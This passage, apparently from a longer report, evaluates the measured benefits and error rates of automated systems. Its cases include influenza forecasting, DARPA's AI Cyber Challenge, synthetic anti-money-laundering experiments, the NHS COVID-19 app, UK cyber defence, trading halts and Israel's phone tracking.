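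Recent influenza results are more encouraging. In *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) examined forecasts of US hospital admissions up to three weeks ahead. They found that, nationally, the CDC's standard ensemble had 30% less error than the baseline in 2022–23, 26% less in 2023–24 and 44% less in 2024–25, a hard season with more than one peak. The ensemble was still somewhat overconfident, as its 95% ranges contained the true number 81% of the time in the first season and about 91% in the next two.

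Frutos and colleagues also tried giving more weight to models that had recently done well. This often helped, but no weighting scheme won every time. One based on the previous six weeks of results beat the standard ensemble in the first two seasons but lost to it in the third, when the trend changed quickly. Any pipeline that refits itself automatically has this problem, because it is fitted to conditions that may already have ended.

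The CDC's live influenza challenge has also tested generative AI. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* describes Influpaint, which predicts the coming weeks much as image software fills in missing parts of a picture. It ranked ninth of 17 systems in 2022–23, and its 50% ranges contained the outcome only 36% of the time. The method was then improved, and by 2024–25 it was among the top models. *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes* reports that a different data-driven model beat both the baseline and one of the best established models in the first five weeks of the 2024–25 season. Five weeks is a short period, although good forecasts are especially valuable early in a season. These rankings don't show that either model can predict the effect of a school closure.

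### The AI Cyber Challenge

Automated systems are easier to test on software than on epidemics, because organisers can plant a flaw and know the right answer. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, did this in its two-year AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. In the final, AI systems from seven teams worked for about 143 hours without human help. They had to find flaws in real open-source programs, prove each one with an input that triggered it, and write a patch.

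The seven systems in the final together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). These combined totals overstate what any one system could do. The 43 patched flaws are 68% of all those planted and 80% of those found, although DARPA says that teams patched 68% of the flaws they identified. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37% and patched 25%. The systems in the final also found real flaws that nobody had planted, 18 by DARPA's count and 25 by the later count of Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) in *SoK*.

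Teams took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch and spent about $152 per task, counting any successful submission as a task, such as proving a flaw or judging a bug report. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending at $359,000. That is about $6,600 for each of the 54 flaws (43 planted and 11 real) that DARPA says teams patched. The seven systems duplicated much of each other's work, so one good system would probably cost less per patch.

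Zhang and colleagues had access to the full competition database. Many of them work at Georgia Tech, part of the winning team, but much of what they report is unflattering to the finalists. A standard tool that feeds programs random inputs could find 34 of the 63 planted flaws under laboratory conditions. Patch accuracy was 84% for the winner, Team Atlanta, but 32% for third-placed Theori, mostly because of bursts of bad submissions on one or two challenges.

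They also gave two simpler AI agents the planted flaws and inputs that triggered them. Human reviewers then checked the patches that had passed every automatic check, and found mistakes in 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's. One patch stopped an image library from crashing but gave pictures the wrong colours along their edges. Others stopped an endless loop by imposing an arbitrary limit, without fixing its cause. Both agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and newer models probably make fewer such mistakes. But the human review took two person-weeks, and an organisation that installed patches as fast as AI wrote them would have to skip it.

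The final also included 13 warnings from code-checking tools, eight correct and five false. The most that any team judged correctly was ten. Three teams, including the winner, endorsed a warning only when they had supporting evidence and never rejected one. They could confirm true alarms but stopped no false ones, so their q in the break-even condition was zero.

### From simulated networks to real ones

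In 2021, defence researchers from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US began a series of contests called CAGE. The contests cover defence against a live intruder, which the AI Cyber Challenge did not include. Entrants train a program by trial and error to defend a simulated network. The second contest, in 2022, used a network of 13 machines. On each turn the defender could inspect a machine, remove malicious software, set up a decoy or restore a machine from a clean copy.

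Under the scoring rules, the defender lost 0.1 points for every turn that an intruder controlled a user's computer, 1 point for every turn on a server, and 10 points whenever the intruder disrupted the main operational server. The defender also lost 1 point for restoring a machine. If we ignore the risk of spread, restoring a user's computer is worthwhile when the intruder would otherwise hold it for more than ten turns. The organisers chose these penalties, and a defender trained on them would restore a hospital's patient monitor as readily as an office laptop. The fourth contest, in 2024, was more realistic in this respect. Its simulated employees could set off false alarms, and the defenders lost points when those employees could not work.

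In *Beyond CAGE* (2022), Melody Wolk and colleagues, who came second in that year's contest, tested how well their defenders coped with change. All of them did worse on altered networks and against an unfamiliar attacker, even though that attacker was less efficient than the ones they had trained against.

These defenders also rely on a complete list of machines and a defined result for each action, which the simulator provides and a real network would not. Real networks contain machines nobody has listed, and their monitoring software misses events. Restoring a server can take hours or fail, and an intruder may notice the attempt and change plans.

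More realistic test networks can remove some of these differences. Lujo Bauer and Vyas Sekar of Carnegie Mellon University report that AI attackers carried out complex attacks on realistic networks within minutes, for a few tens of dollars. They also report that decoys and other deceptive defences could slow and help defeat most of them. Their summary gives few figures. They call for better testbeds, which suggests that they do not consider the question settled.

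The AI Cyber Challenge gives a rough measure of how much ability automated systems lose outside the laboratory, although it was only a contest. The two simpler agents patched nine planted flaws that no finalist patched. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mostly to engineering problems. One program was so large that its test files could fill a system's disks, and preparing it took most of the half-hour that Team Atlanta allowed for each patch. The second- and third-placed teams' systems stopped working partway through the final. Team Atlanta scored nearly 80% more than the runner-up, largely because its system kept running.

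DARPA then offered $1.4 million to finalists who used their tools on important software. By March 2026, the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and earned $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The tools did work on real software, but only after the teams had modified them to find naturally occurring flaws and write reports people could read.

Operators of critical infrastructure have been slower to adopt the tools. Theori had agreements with fewer than five of them, and some interested firms could not get the necessary permissions. The delays give operators time to check whether a patch that passes its tests would still stop equipment such as a pump, though a vendor might see them only as obstruction.

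### Synthetic payments in Project Aurora and Project Hertha

Banks can rarely share real customer records for experiments, and nobody knows which real accounts belong to undetected criminals. The Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, therefore generated artificial payments and hid simulated money laundering among them.

BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* (2023) compared three views of the same payments: each bank's own data, all the data within a country, and data joined across borders. Single banks applying simple rules found at most 25% of the launderers. A model that analysed networks of payments across borders found about 80%. The Hub later reported that these methods detected up to three times more laundering and cut false positives by up to 80%.

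Fused data were responsible for only part of this gain. Most of the trained models produced about 40% fewer false positives than the rules even when each bank worked alone. With national data, the reduction was about 75%. If the rules produced 100 false positives, machine learning alone would leave about 60, and adding national data would leave about 25. Joining the data therefore reduced false positives considerably in this experiment, but a bank that already uses machine learning would see a smaller reduction than the 75% measured against simple rules.

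*Project Hertha*, by the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, used that harder comparison. Its data covered 1.8 million accounts, 308 million transactions and 2,000 laundering schemes. The simulated banks had full data on their own customers. The payment system had data on payments between all the banks, but only their time, amount, purpose and coded account identifiers. Every method flagged the 1% of accounts it scored as riskiest, and about 1% of accounts were illicit.

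| Illicit accounts found | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks using the payment system's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known types of scheme | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New types of scheme | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All types | 44% | 39% | 49% |

The Hub reports an overall gain of 12%, the relative increase from 44% to 49%. For new types of scheme, the relative gain was 26%. Because the number of flagged accounts was about the same as the number of illicit ones, the share of alarms that were wrong fell from roughly 56% to 51%. For every 10,000 accounts flagged, about 500 fewer innocent customers would come under suspicion, but about 5,100 still would. The Hub calls the improvement material but small.

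The threshold made a much larger difference. When the payment system flagged only the riskiest 0.2% of accounts, 5% of its alarms were wrong, but it would have found only about a fifth of the illicit accounts. When the Hub lowered the threshold until the system found 51% of the illicit accounts, 73% of the alarms were wrong. A bank could reasonably use the first setting to hold payments and the second to choose accounts for an analyst to examine. The Hub's design sent the scores to banks for investigation and did not freeze anything automatically.

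Both projects suggest that fused data help most against schemes that span many banks. Neither measured how much crime a faster response would prevent, or how long an innocent customer would wait for a wrongly held payment.

### Adaptation, bad data and other uses

A fixed set of simulated criminals cannot adapt to a system as people can. Project Aurora assumed that laundering patterns stayed stable over time. Project Hertha withheld three types of scheme from its models during training, but experts had written all of them in advance. No simulated criminal switched to cash or smaller payments after noticing which accounts the banks were investigating. The banks in Danielsson and Uthemann's model, by contrast, react to one another. In epidemics, adaptation can make a good forecast look inaccurate. Cramer and colleagues point out that forecasts may influence the decisions that shape the outbreak,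 so an alarming forecast could keep people at home and prevent the deaths it predicted.

Synthetic data are also unusually clean. Aurora's had no missing fields, whereas the scoring of influenza forecasts had to stop in May 2024 when US hospitals no longer had to report admissions. The labels are a more serious problem, because a simulation's designers know every criminal account and can tell the model which ones they are. Real banks know mainly the cases that their existing systems and investigators have caught. A model trained on those cases may learn to miss the same kinds of crime, and the bank will have no easy way to notice. Labels made a large difference in Project Hertha, where the models found 39% of illicit accounts with them and only 6% without them. Without labels, more than nine in ten of the models' alarms were wrong.

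It is also impossible to tell from a high score who will use a system or for what purpose. Someone could train the network analysis that finds launderers to look for donors to a banned political party by supplying a list of known donors. Aurora tested privacy-enhancing technologies, which let institutions analyse joint data without revealing all their records to one another, but these do not by themselves restrict what the analysts look for. Hertha's payment system had only coded identifiers, but the Hub notes that many real payment systems also hold names and addresses. The Hub left legal and regulatory questions out of the project, so the experiment did not test any rule that would stop a government from adding names later.

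## Measured benefits of systems in use

To measure what a system in use achieves, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it. They can compare places that use the system more with places that use it less, compare the periods before and after a change, or model each step from the action to its effect. The NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales is unusually well studied because researchers have used all three methods on it.

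### How the NHS app turned Bluetooth signals into notices

The app launched in September 2020. While two phones were near each other, each measured the other's Bluetooth signal about every 3.6 minutes and estimated the distance from the signal's strength, according to the NHS's *Risk-scoring algorithm* (2020). The estimates were rough because signal strength also depends on the surroundings and on where people carry their phones.

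If a user tested positive and agreed to share the app's data, every phone that had been near theirs calculated a score:

risk score = proximity × duration × infectiousness

*Digital measurement of SARS-CoV-2 transmission risk from 7 million contacts* (Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues, 2023) uses a risk scale on which 15 minutes at two metres from someone of standard infectiousness scores 1. Distance made no difference to the score within one metre, but beyond that the score fell with the square of the distance. Infectiousness depended on how close the contact was to the day the infected person's symptoms began. The phone issued a notice if any period of up to 30 minutes scored above 1.11. Half an hour at three metres from someone of standard infectiousness scored about 0.9 and produced no notice, while the same contact with someone in the most infectious phase scored 2.2 and produced one.

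The NHS test and trace app sent isolation notices without an official checking them first, and they usually arrived within four hours. But the app only advised people to isolate for ten days, and they had no legal duty to comply, as Irwin Mitchell's *Employers guide to the NHS test and trace app* (2021) explained. The app was also decentralised, so records of who had been near whom stayed on the phones. Israel, by contrast, had its security service trace contacts from phone location data.

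### Cases and deaths averted

Wymant and colleagues published the first national estimate in *Nature* in 2021, covering the app's first three months. *Impact of NHS COVID 19 app* (Kendall, 2021), a summary by one of the co-authors, describes two methods, one modelling the effect of the notices that phones sent each day and the other comparing areas with higher and lower app use. Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues extended the model to the whole first year in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (2023). The table combines their results with the earlier estimates of deaths reported in the systematic review *Comparative effectiveness of contact tracing interventions*.

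| Period and method | Cases averted (range) | Deaths averted (range) |
|---|---|---|
| First three months, model of notices | 284,000 (108,000–450,000) | 4,200 (1,600–6,600) |
| First three months, comparison of areas | 594,000 (317,000–914,000) | 8,700 (4,700–13,500) |
| First year, model of notices | about 1 million (450,000–1.4 million) | 9,600 (4,600–13,000) |

England and Wales recorded 1.9 million cases in those first three months, so the app prevented about 13% of the cases that would otherwise have occurred by one method and 24% by the other. Comparing areas can capture effects that the model leaves out, such as people going out less to avoid a notice. The resulting estimate can also include the effects of other differences between areas, such as how many residents could work from home.

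Some of the best evidence comes from a software change on 29 October 2020, when the app's operators lowered the risk threshold. The number of notices per case rose by a factor of 2.9, and the estimated effect of the app rose by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. The model's estimate rises almost automatically with the number of notices, which is one of its inputs, so the comparison of areas is more informative. However, England began a second lockdown a week after the change, which makes it harder to isolate the app's effect even in that comparison.

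For the full year, Kendall and colleagues multiplied five quantities for each day:

cases averted = notices × share infected × share of infectious period remaining × reduction in risky contacts × size of the later chain of infections

Phones sent about 7 million notices that year. Suppose that 6% of the recipients were infected, that half of their infectious period remained, and that they cut risky contacts by 60%. That is equivalent to 126,000 infected people avoiding all risky contacts for their whole infectious period. To reach the estimate of a million prevented infections, each of them would have to prevent about eight later infections. Even if my round numbers are somewhat off, most of the estimated benefit must come from people further down the chain, whom nobody could identify.

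The published range mostly reflects different assumptions about how much people reduced their risky contacts (38% to 82% before the Delta variant and 20% to 60% afterwards), so it is not a confidence interval for the whole calculation. The model also assumes that every other policy would have stayed the same without the app. If ministers would have imposed a lockdown sooner, the chains of infection would have been shorter and the true benefit smaller. The estimate of deaths may be too high if app users and the people they would have infected were healthier than average, because it assumes they were as likely to die as the general population. The model may also understate the benefit, because it counts only infected recipients who reported a positive test and leaves out most indirect effects.

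The evaluators were also close to the project. Christophe Fraser, a senior member of their team, led the scientists who advised on the app, and one of the paper's authors worked for the agency that ran it. *The epidemiological impact of the Canadian COVID Alert app* (Sun, Shaw and colleagues, 2022) used a similar model and estimated a much smaller effect, with Canada's national app averting at most 10,894 infections and 101 deaths. The two apps worked in much the same way, so the gap probably comes from how many people used them and reported positive tests, and from how widely the virus was spreading.

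By the central estimates for England and Wales, phones sent about seven notices for each case averted and 730 for each death averted. *Identifying Barriers to the Adoption of Digital Contact Tracing Apps in England* notes that the government spent £76 million on development in the hope of avoiding another lockdown, and that two more followed. The app could still have reduced infections, but a reduction of 13% or 24% offsets less than half of one doubling in a growing epidemic, so the app could hardly have replaced a lockdown.

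### The mass notifications of July 2021

The Covid-19 app sent 360,000 notices to phones in England and Wales in the last week of June 2021. It sent almost 700,000 in the week to 21 July, a record that left many employers short of staff, according to LBC's *Covid-19 app updated to cut number of people isolating as ‘pingdemic’ continues* (2021).

Most people notified by the NHS COVID-19 app were probably not infected. Ferretti and colleagues examined 7 million notified contacts from April 2021 to February 2022, of whom 240,000, or 3.4%, reported a positive test. Infections among UK adults were two to three times as common as recorded cases. If the same ratio held for notified people, around 7% to 10% of them were infected. They were still at higher risk than other users. Kendall and colleagues found that the odds of a positive test were always at least 2.4 times as high for recently notified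 users as for others, and 77 times as high at the peak in May 2021.

On 2 August the government changed the app to look for contacts over the previous two days, instead of five, when a user without symptoms tested positive. The UK government's *NHS COVID-19 app updated to notify fewer contacts to isolate* also reported that the app had averted over 50,000 cases in the first three weeks of July, assuming that 60% of people complied. From 16 August, fully vaccinated contacts in England no longer had to isolate.

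Leng, Hill and colleagues (2022) modelled the five-day and two-day windows in *The effect of notification window length on the epidemiological impact*. If everyone used the app and obeyed it, the five-day window would reduce onward transmission by 52% and the two-day window by 32%. The shorter window would do better only if the longer one drove away more than 40% of active users. The number of phones with contact tracing switched on fell by about 24%, from 13.9 million in late June to 10.6 million in late September. This is well below 40%, but phone counts do not show how many people had stopped obeying the notices or how many more would have left under the old rule. The change was easier to justify as a way to reduce disruption than as a way to reduce infections.

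A different change might have preserved more of the benefit. Ferretti and colleagues found that half of all notified exposures lasted 40 minutes or less, but 82% of the transmissions they detected came from exposures of more than an hour. A one-hour threshold would therefore have kept about four-fifths of the benefit with fewer than half of the notices. Officials did not have this analysis in July 2021, but the researchers think similar work could be ready within weeks of a new pathogen emerging.

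### Blocking floods of traffic and isolating intruders

In a distributed denial-of-service attack, many machines send traffic to a website until it can no longer serve real visitors. Protective software compares incoming traffic with the normal pattern and drops or diverts whatever looks like part of the attack, often before the security team knows about it. Blocking these attacks is a good candidate for automation under the break-even condition, because the harm starts within seconds and operators can quickly remove a wrong block. The software can still make serious mistakes, for instance when a rush for concert tickets resembles an attack.

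Security companies count the attacks they block, but these counts measure avoided harm poorly. Some attacks are too small to take a site down, and a company can record one long campaign as a single attack or as hundreds. Even the number of attacks is hard to establish. Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues (2024) brought together researchers from industry and universities to compare their assessments in *The Age of DDoScovery*. Measuring the benefit would require other data, such as outage records from similar customers with and without automatic protection.

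Automatic containment disconnects a machine or locks an account that an intruder seems to control. There is little public evidence on how much harm it prevents, partly because the necessary data are often proprietary and reveal how a company's network is organised, as *After the Breach* (2024) explains. Researchers more often measure how well systems detect intruders. *Hopper* (2021), for example, tests a system that looks for intruders moving between machines with stolen logins. Its developers inserted 326 artificial attacks into a real organisation's login records and counted how many the system found.

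The system also raised 3,560 false alarms in 396 days, or 0.12% of the 2.94 million logins. That is about nine a day, which a security team could check. But the only known attack in the original records was an exercise by the organisation's own testers, so software that locked an account after every alarm would have locked thousands of accounts wrongly and one correctly. If a reviewer would stop half of the false alarms, locking accounts without waiting for review would be worthwhile only if the delay did about 1,800 times as much harm as a wrong lockout. That could be true when the lockout lasts ten minutes and the alternative is ransomware across the whole company, but it is much less likely when the response is to disconnect a server that thousands of customers use.

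*SecODD* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a server renames many files during an approved migration. An AI agent mistakes this for ransomware and isolates the server, which interrupts a service for customers. *SecODD* recommends requiring two independent signs of ransomware before isolation, and suspending the agent's authority if it keeps making mistakes on the same type of critical machine.

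### The UK's Active Cyber Defence programme

The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, has run Active Cyber Defence since 2016. The programme automates responses to common, unsophisticated attacks. Its Takedown Service finds malicious websites and asks the companies hosting them to remove them. Protective DNS stops computers in public bodies from looking up the addresses of known malicious sites. Mail Check helps organisations publish instructions for other mail servers to reject forged email.

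The NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence* reports takedowns of 2.4 million web addresses in 2022, down from 3.1 million in 2021. That drop could mean less crime or worse detection. The UK's share of the world's phishing sites, which imitate trusted organisations to steal personal details, fell from 5.3% in June 2016 to 1.7% in December 2022. The NCSC says it cannot directly attribute this fall to takedowns.

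The share would also fall if criminals moved their sites abroad, where they could still rob people in Britain. Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, joked that his job was not to beat cybercrime but "to send it to France", according to *UK Active Cyber Defence* (Stevens, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019). How long sites stay online is a more useful measure. The median phishing site hosted in the UK stayed online for seven hours in 2022, down from ten in 2021. Faster removal probably means fewer victims, but the NCSC did not count them.

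The email results are more convincing. In one 30-day period, criminals sent 83 million emails that falsely claimed to come from ministerial departments, and mail servers following the departments' instructions blocked 99.6% of them. In the health sector, where fewer organisations had strict instructions, mail servers blocked only 25%. One large public body had suffered up to 40,000 forgeries a day, and the abuse stopped after it adopted strict instructions. Such a sudden change is hard to explain any other way. Criminals could still write from a similar-looking address, so the number of people they cheated may have fallen by much less than the number of forgeries delivered.

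Other comparisons are subject to selection bias. Among schools that used Mail Check, 41% had a strict policy, compared with 9% in a benchmark sample of English schools. This may be partly because schools that already cared about security were more likely to sign up.

Protective DNS blocked 11 billion of the 810 billion requests it handled in 2022. The NCSC notes that a rise in blocks could mean more attacks, better detection or both. One infected computer can also repeat the same request thousands of times. Nominet, the company that runs the service, paid for a review that estimated savings of up to £223 million a year (Nominet, *UK public sector protected from up to £223 million annual loss*, 2022).

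Stevens and colleagues, at King's College London, set out to evaluate the NCSC's Active Cyber Defence programme independently. They concluded that it had brought genuine benefits, but they relied heavily on the NCSC's own figures and had no comparison group. The more recent figures are also mostly counts. HSToday's *Cyberattacks increase over 50% in past year, UK security agency says* reports 1.2 million phishing campaigns removed, half of them within an hour. RUSI (2025), a British defence think tank, notes that the NCSC is still investing in research into which interventions work, and that "highly significant" cyber incidents rose by 50% in a year. That rise is weak evidence against Active Cyber Defence, because the programme does not target the most sophisticated attackers.

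### Trading halts and the magnet effect

Trading halts leave much better public records, because exchanges record every price. In 2012, two years after the flash crash, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved a rule called limit up-limit down. The rule sets a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes and prevents trades outside it. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange pauses trading in that share for five minutes.

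The rule had its hardest early test on 24 August 2015, when fears about the Chinese economy caused heavy selling. The largest fund tracking the S&P 500 had fallen more than 5% before the market opened, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). Exchanges imposed 1,278 trading halts that day. More than 80% involved exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold many shares but trade like a single share, according to InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24*.

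One safeguard seems to have triggered another, which fits Perrow's warning that safety devices can interact. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that crash protections kept nearly half of the shares these funds held from starting to trade at the New York Stock Exchange's normal opening time. Traders normally value a fund by adding up the prices of the shares it holds. Without those prices, buyers offered much less, the funds' prices fell sharply, and the falls set off the trading halts.

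It is harder to tell whether the halts did more good than harm overall. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* presented the SEC's research as blaming trading rules and opening procedures. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings on the SEC’s August 24 Data Dump*, described the same document as purely factual, with little conjecture and no recommendations. A factual account of that morning does not show what would have happened without the halts.

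The exchanges' inconsistent responses had made matters worse, and in 2016 the exchanges began to harmonise them, according to Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016). Under later amendments, other exchanges must wait to resume trading a share until its main exchange has reopened it through an auction. If buyers and sellers remain far apart, the range of prices allowed in that auction widens in steps.

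Hautsch and Horvath offered a better counterfactual in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019). They studied the single-share pauses that US exchanges introduced after the flash crash, comparing changes in paused shares with changes in similar shares that kept trading. Pauses tended to interrupt a price trend, which is part of their purpose, but volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose afterward. A pause might still be worthwhile if it stops an absurd price from spreading.

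Traders also respond before a halt happens. Someone who expects trading to stop when the market has fallen 5% has a reason to sell at 4%, while they still can. If many people do this, their sales push the price to the limit and trigger the halt they expected. This is called the magnet effect, which Avanidhar Subrahmanyam modelled in 1994.

A Chinese rule that took effect in January 2016 stopped all share trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index moved by 5%, and closed the market for the day if it moved by 7%. The index reached both limits on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rule from the next day and acknowledged a magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell as a halt approaches.

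The narrow gap between the limits probably made the selling worse. After the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would leave investors unable to sell until the next day. But they had other reasons to sell that week, including a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders, and two days of losses are too few to separate these causes from the effect of the limits.

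Evidence from other markets is mixed. In *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (2007), David Abad and Roberto Pascual found no magnet effect on the Spanish exchange, where reaching a limit led to a short auction instead of a long stop. US exchanges halted the whole market four times in March 2020, each time at the first limit of 7%, and a group they later convened found no significant magnet effect. The exchanges were judging their own mechanism, but the US limits were also much further apart than China's, with the second at 13%. The size of the effect therefore seems to depend on how close the limits are and how long traders expect to be locked out.

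### Holding suspicious payments

Holding a payment gives the bank time to investigate and the customer time to reconsider. This matters most when a fraudster has persuaded the customer to send the money, because a customer who is still on the phone with the fraudster may confirm the payment if the bank only asks. Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to delay a payment for up to four business days when they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

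Comparing fraud losses before and after that date would be misleading. In the same month, the UK began requiring banks to reimburse most victims of this type of fraud, which gave banks a strong reason to improve their other defences. Adding up the value of stopped payments would exaggerate the benefit, because some victims send the money through another bank and some customers abandon legitimate payments when they can no longer wait.

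A bank could better estimate the effect of holding payments by comparing those just above and just below its risk threshold. If it holds payments with a risk score above 80, those scoring 79 and 81 should be almost equally risky, so the difference in what those customers eventually lost would be a reasonable estimate of the effect of a hold, at least near the threshold. The bank would need to trace the money to other banks and record missed rent, failed house purchases and other harm to innocent customers. Otherwise it would measure only the side of the break-even condition that favours holding.

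### Why these measurements miss power

The NHS app could have produced much the same health benefit with a very different distribution of power. *Risk scoring calculation for the current NHSx contact tracing app* (Briers, Charalambides and Holmes, 2020) describes an earlier version that uploaded a user's recent contacts to a central database when the user reported symptoms. None of the five quantities in Kendall and colleagues' formula depends on who holds those records, so the estimate of deaths averted would have been the same for both versions if they had sent the same notices and people had responded in the same way. The earlier version, however, would have given the state a partial record of who met whom.

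Limiting that power also made the benefit harder to measure. Kendall attributes the wide range of the early estimates partly to data that were private by design. The UK's data protection regulator had to approve the app's design and data collection, as did Google and Apple, whose software the decentralised version relied on. Requiring the companies' approval restrained the government but also gave two foreign firms a say over a national health measure, and infection counts do not capture either effect.

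Active Cyber Defence raises a similar problem as it grows. Stevens and colleagues noted that the NCSC had no power to force anyone to adopt its tools, but they also warned about mission creep. They wanted a parliamentary committee to monitor the programme, and the data protection regulator to ensure that personal data did not reach GCHQ's intelligence systems. The programme then covered mainly the public sector. Since 2024, a service called Share and Defend has sent lists of malicious sites to internet providers, which automatically block customers from visiting those sites. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's Cyber Service for Telcos Blocks One Billion Malicious Site Attempts* reports the total. If someone wrongly added a lawful protest site to the list, every blocked visit to it would increase that total and look like extra protection. Finding the mistake would require an outsider who could inspect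 the list, and a way for the site's owner to challenge it.

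## Audits of how often deployed systems were wrong

Outsiders have occasionally been able to inspect a deployed pipeline and count its mistakes. The public usually hears the result as a single "error rate", which can mislead because people divide by different totals. For example, 92% of the accounts flagged by the bank screening test described earlier were innocent, but the test flagged only 1% of all innocent accounts.

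An operator deciding whether a system should act before anyone reviews its alarms needs to know what share of flagged cases were innocent (1 − p in the break-even condition). Auditors can often estimate this share because the operator has a list of the people it acted against. They can seldom tell how many real cases a system missed, because nobody investigates the people it never flagged. Some published error rates divide by the number of people who appealed, who are rarely typical. Auditors also have to decide what counts as a mistake, which was especially hard in Israel.

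### Israel's phone tracking

In March 2020 the Israeli government told Shin Bet, the domestic security service, to trace the contacts of COVID-19 patients with a phone-tracking tool it had developed for counterterrorism. The Health Ministry sent Shin Bet each patient's name, identity number and contact details, according to Deccan Herald's *Israel's coronavirus surveillance tool tests its democratic norms*. Shin Bet searched two weeks of phone data for anyone who had been within two metres of the patient for at least 15 minutes. Those people received a text message ordering them into quarantine. These orders were compulsory, unlike the NHS app's notices. Verfassungsblog's *Tracking Citizens* (2021) explains that anyone who appealed had to stay isolated until the ministry decided.

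The main audit is the State Comptroller of Israel's *Use of Security Service's Tech Capability to Assist with Epidemiological Studies*, whose key figures run to 3 August 2020. Shin Bet, Israel's security service, had listed 499,577 contacts for 43,250 patients, about 11.6 each. Of these contacts, 17,719 (3.5%) later tested positive, compared with about 24% of the contacts whom patients named in interviews.

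It is tempting to conclude that 96.5% of Shin Bet's orders were mistakes. But Shin Bet was looking for people who had been close to a patient, and most such people do not catch the virus. A contact who stayed healthy was still a correct identification. The 3.5% is a yield, meaning the share of listed people who turned out to be infected. If r is the share of listed people who were real contacts, a the share of real contacts who test positive, and u the share of everyone else who does, then

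yield = r × a + (1 − r) × u

If u is close to zero, a yield of 3.5% could come from a perfect list when 3.5% of real contacts test positive, or from a list that was half wrong when 7% of them do. The yield alone therefore cannot show how often Shin Bet was wrong. The NHS app had almost the same yield, 3.4%, although the phones running it measured closeness directly.

The 24% for interviews isn't conclusive either. Patients tend to name the people they live and eat with, who are more likely to be infected than a stranger on the same bus. Interviewers also recorded few contacts, with averages in September 2020 of 3.4 per patient for the ministry's own staff and 4.9 for the army's, according to the State Comptroller of Israel's *Epidemiological Studies to Break the Chain of Transmission*. Longer lists would probably have had a lower yield.

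Later figures fit this explanation. According to ministry totals reported by Deccan Herald, from July 2020 to about the end of the year phone tracking sent 950,000 people into quarantine, of whom 46,000 were infected, a yield of 4.8%. Interviews sent about 900,000, of whom 63,000 (7%) were infected. Interviews still had the higher yield, but by a factor of about 1.4 instead of nearly 7. Shin Bet told the Comptroller in September 2020 that its yield had risen to 4.6%. The ministry, which adjusted for relatives and duplicates, put the yield for the second period of tracking at 7.3%, so part of that rise comes from counting differently.

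The Jerusalem Post's *End Shin Bet surveillance of corona-infected citizens* compared yields of 3% to 7% for phone tracking with 24% for interviews and concluded that Shin Bet had sent three to eight times as many people into quarantine unnecessarily. But three to eight is the ratio of the yields, not of unnecessary quarantines. Even if every quarantine of a healthy contact counts as unnecessary, the unnecessary share was 93% to 97% for phone tracking and 76% for interviews, which makes it less than a third higher for phone tracking. Per infected person found, however, phone tracking quarantined about four to ten times as many healthy people.

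Appeals are more direct evidence of wrong orders. The State Comptroller of Israel found that ministry call centres accepted about 62% of objections to quarantine between 1 July and 26 August 2020, rejected about 13% and closed the rest for other reasons. The 62% covers objections to all quarantine orders, including those that came from interviews, although Israel Hayom (2020) presented it as evidence of Shin Bet's false positives. People quarantined by mistake also had more reason to object, so the error rate among everyone in quarantine was probably lower. But the hotlines were overloaded, and some people with good cases may have given up.

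According to Verfassungsblog, Israeli judges noted that about 40% of the messages examined had proved unjustified, for example because the tool had linked people on different floors of the same building. All Israel News quotes Justice Isaac Amit as saying that almost 400,000 people were wrongly quarantined. This is about 40% of 950,000, so Amit may have applied the rate for examined messages to everyone. Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler of the Israel Democracy Institute estimated that at least 100,000 people were wrongly quarantined. These estimates suggest that between a tenth and two-fifths of the orders were wrong, which is a high error rate for a compulsory two-week quarantine but far below 96.5%.

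The share of all patients that Shin Bet found also depends on the denominator. The State Comptroller of Israel put it at almost 30%. The 17,719 infected contacts were 28.5% of the 62,219 patients whose details the ministry had forwarded, but 41% of the 43,250 whom Shin Bet examined. According to All Israel News, the share fell from 20–30% in July 2020 to 9% in January 2021. The State Comptroller's *Epidemiological Investigations to Break the Covid-19 Infection Chains* (2021) found that interviews and phone tracking together had already identified 48% of confirmed cases as contacts. Some of these people would have isolated or been tested anyway, so the figures do not show how many infections tracing prevented.

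Phone tracking was clearly faster than human contact tracing at first. Of 76 tracing interviews sampled in the Jerusalem district in June and July 2020, about 64% began four or more days after the positive test. After the army helped expand human tracing, the weekly average delay was between 5 and 12 hours. Waiting for a human tracer therefore did much less harm by early 2021 than in mid-2020, which weakened the case for using a security service.

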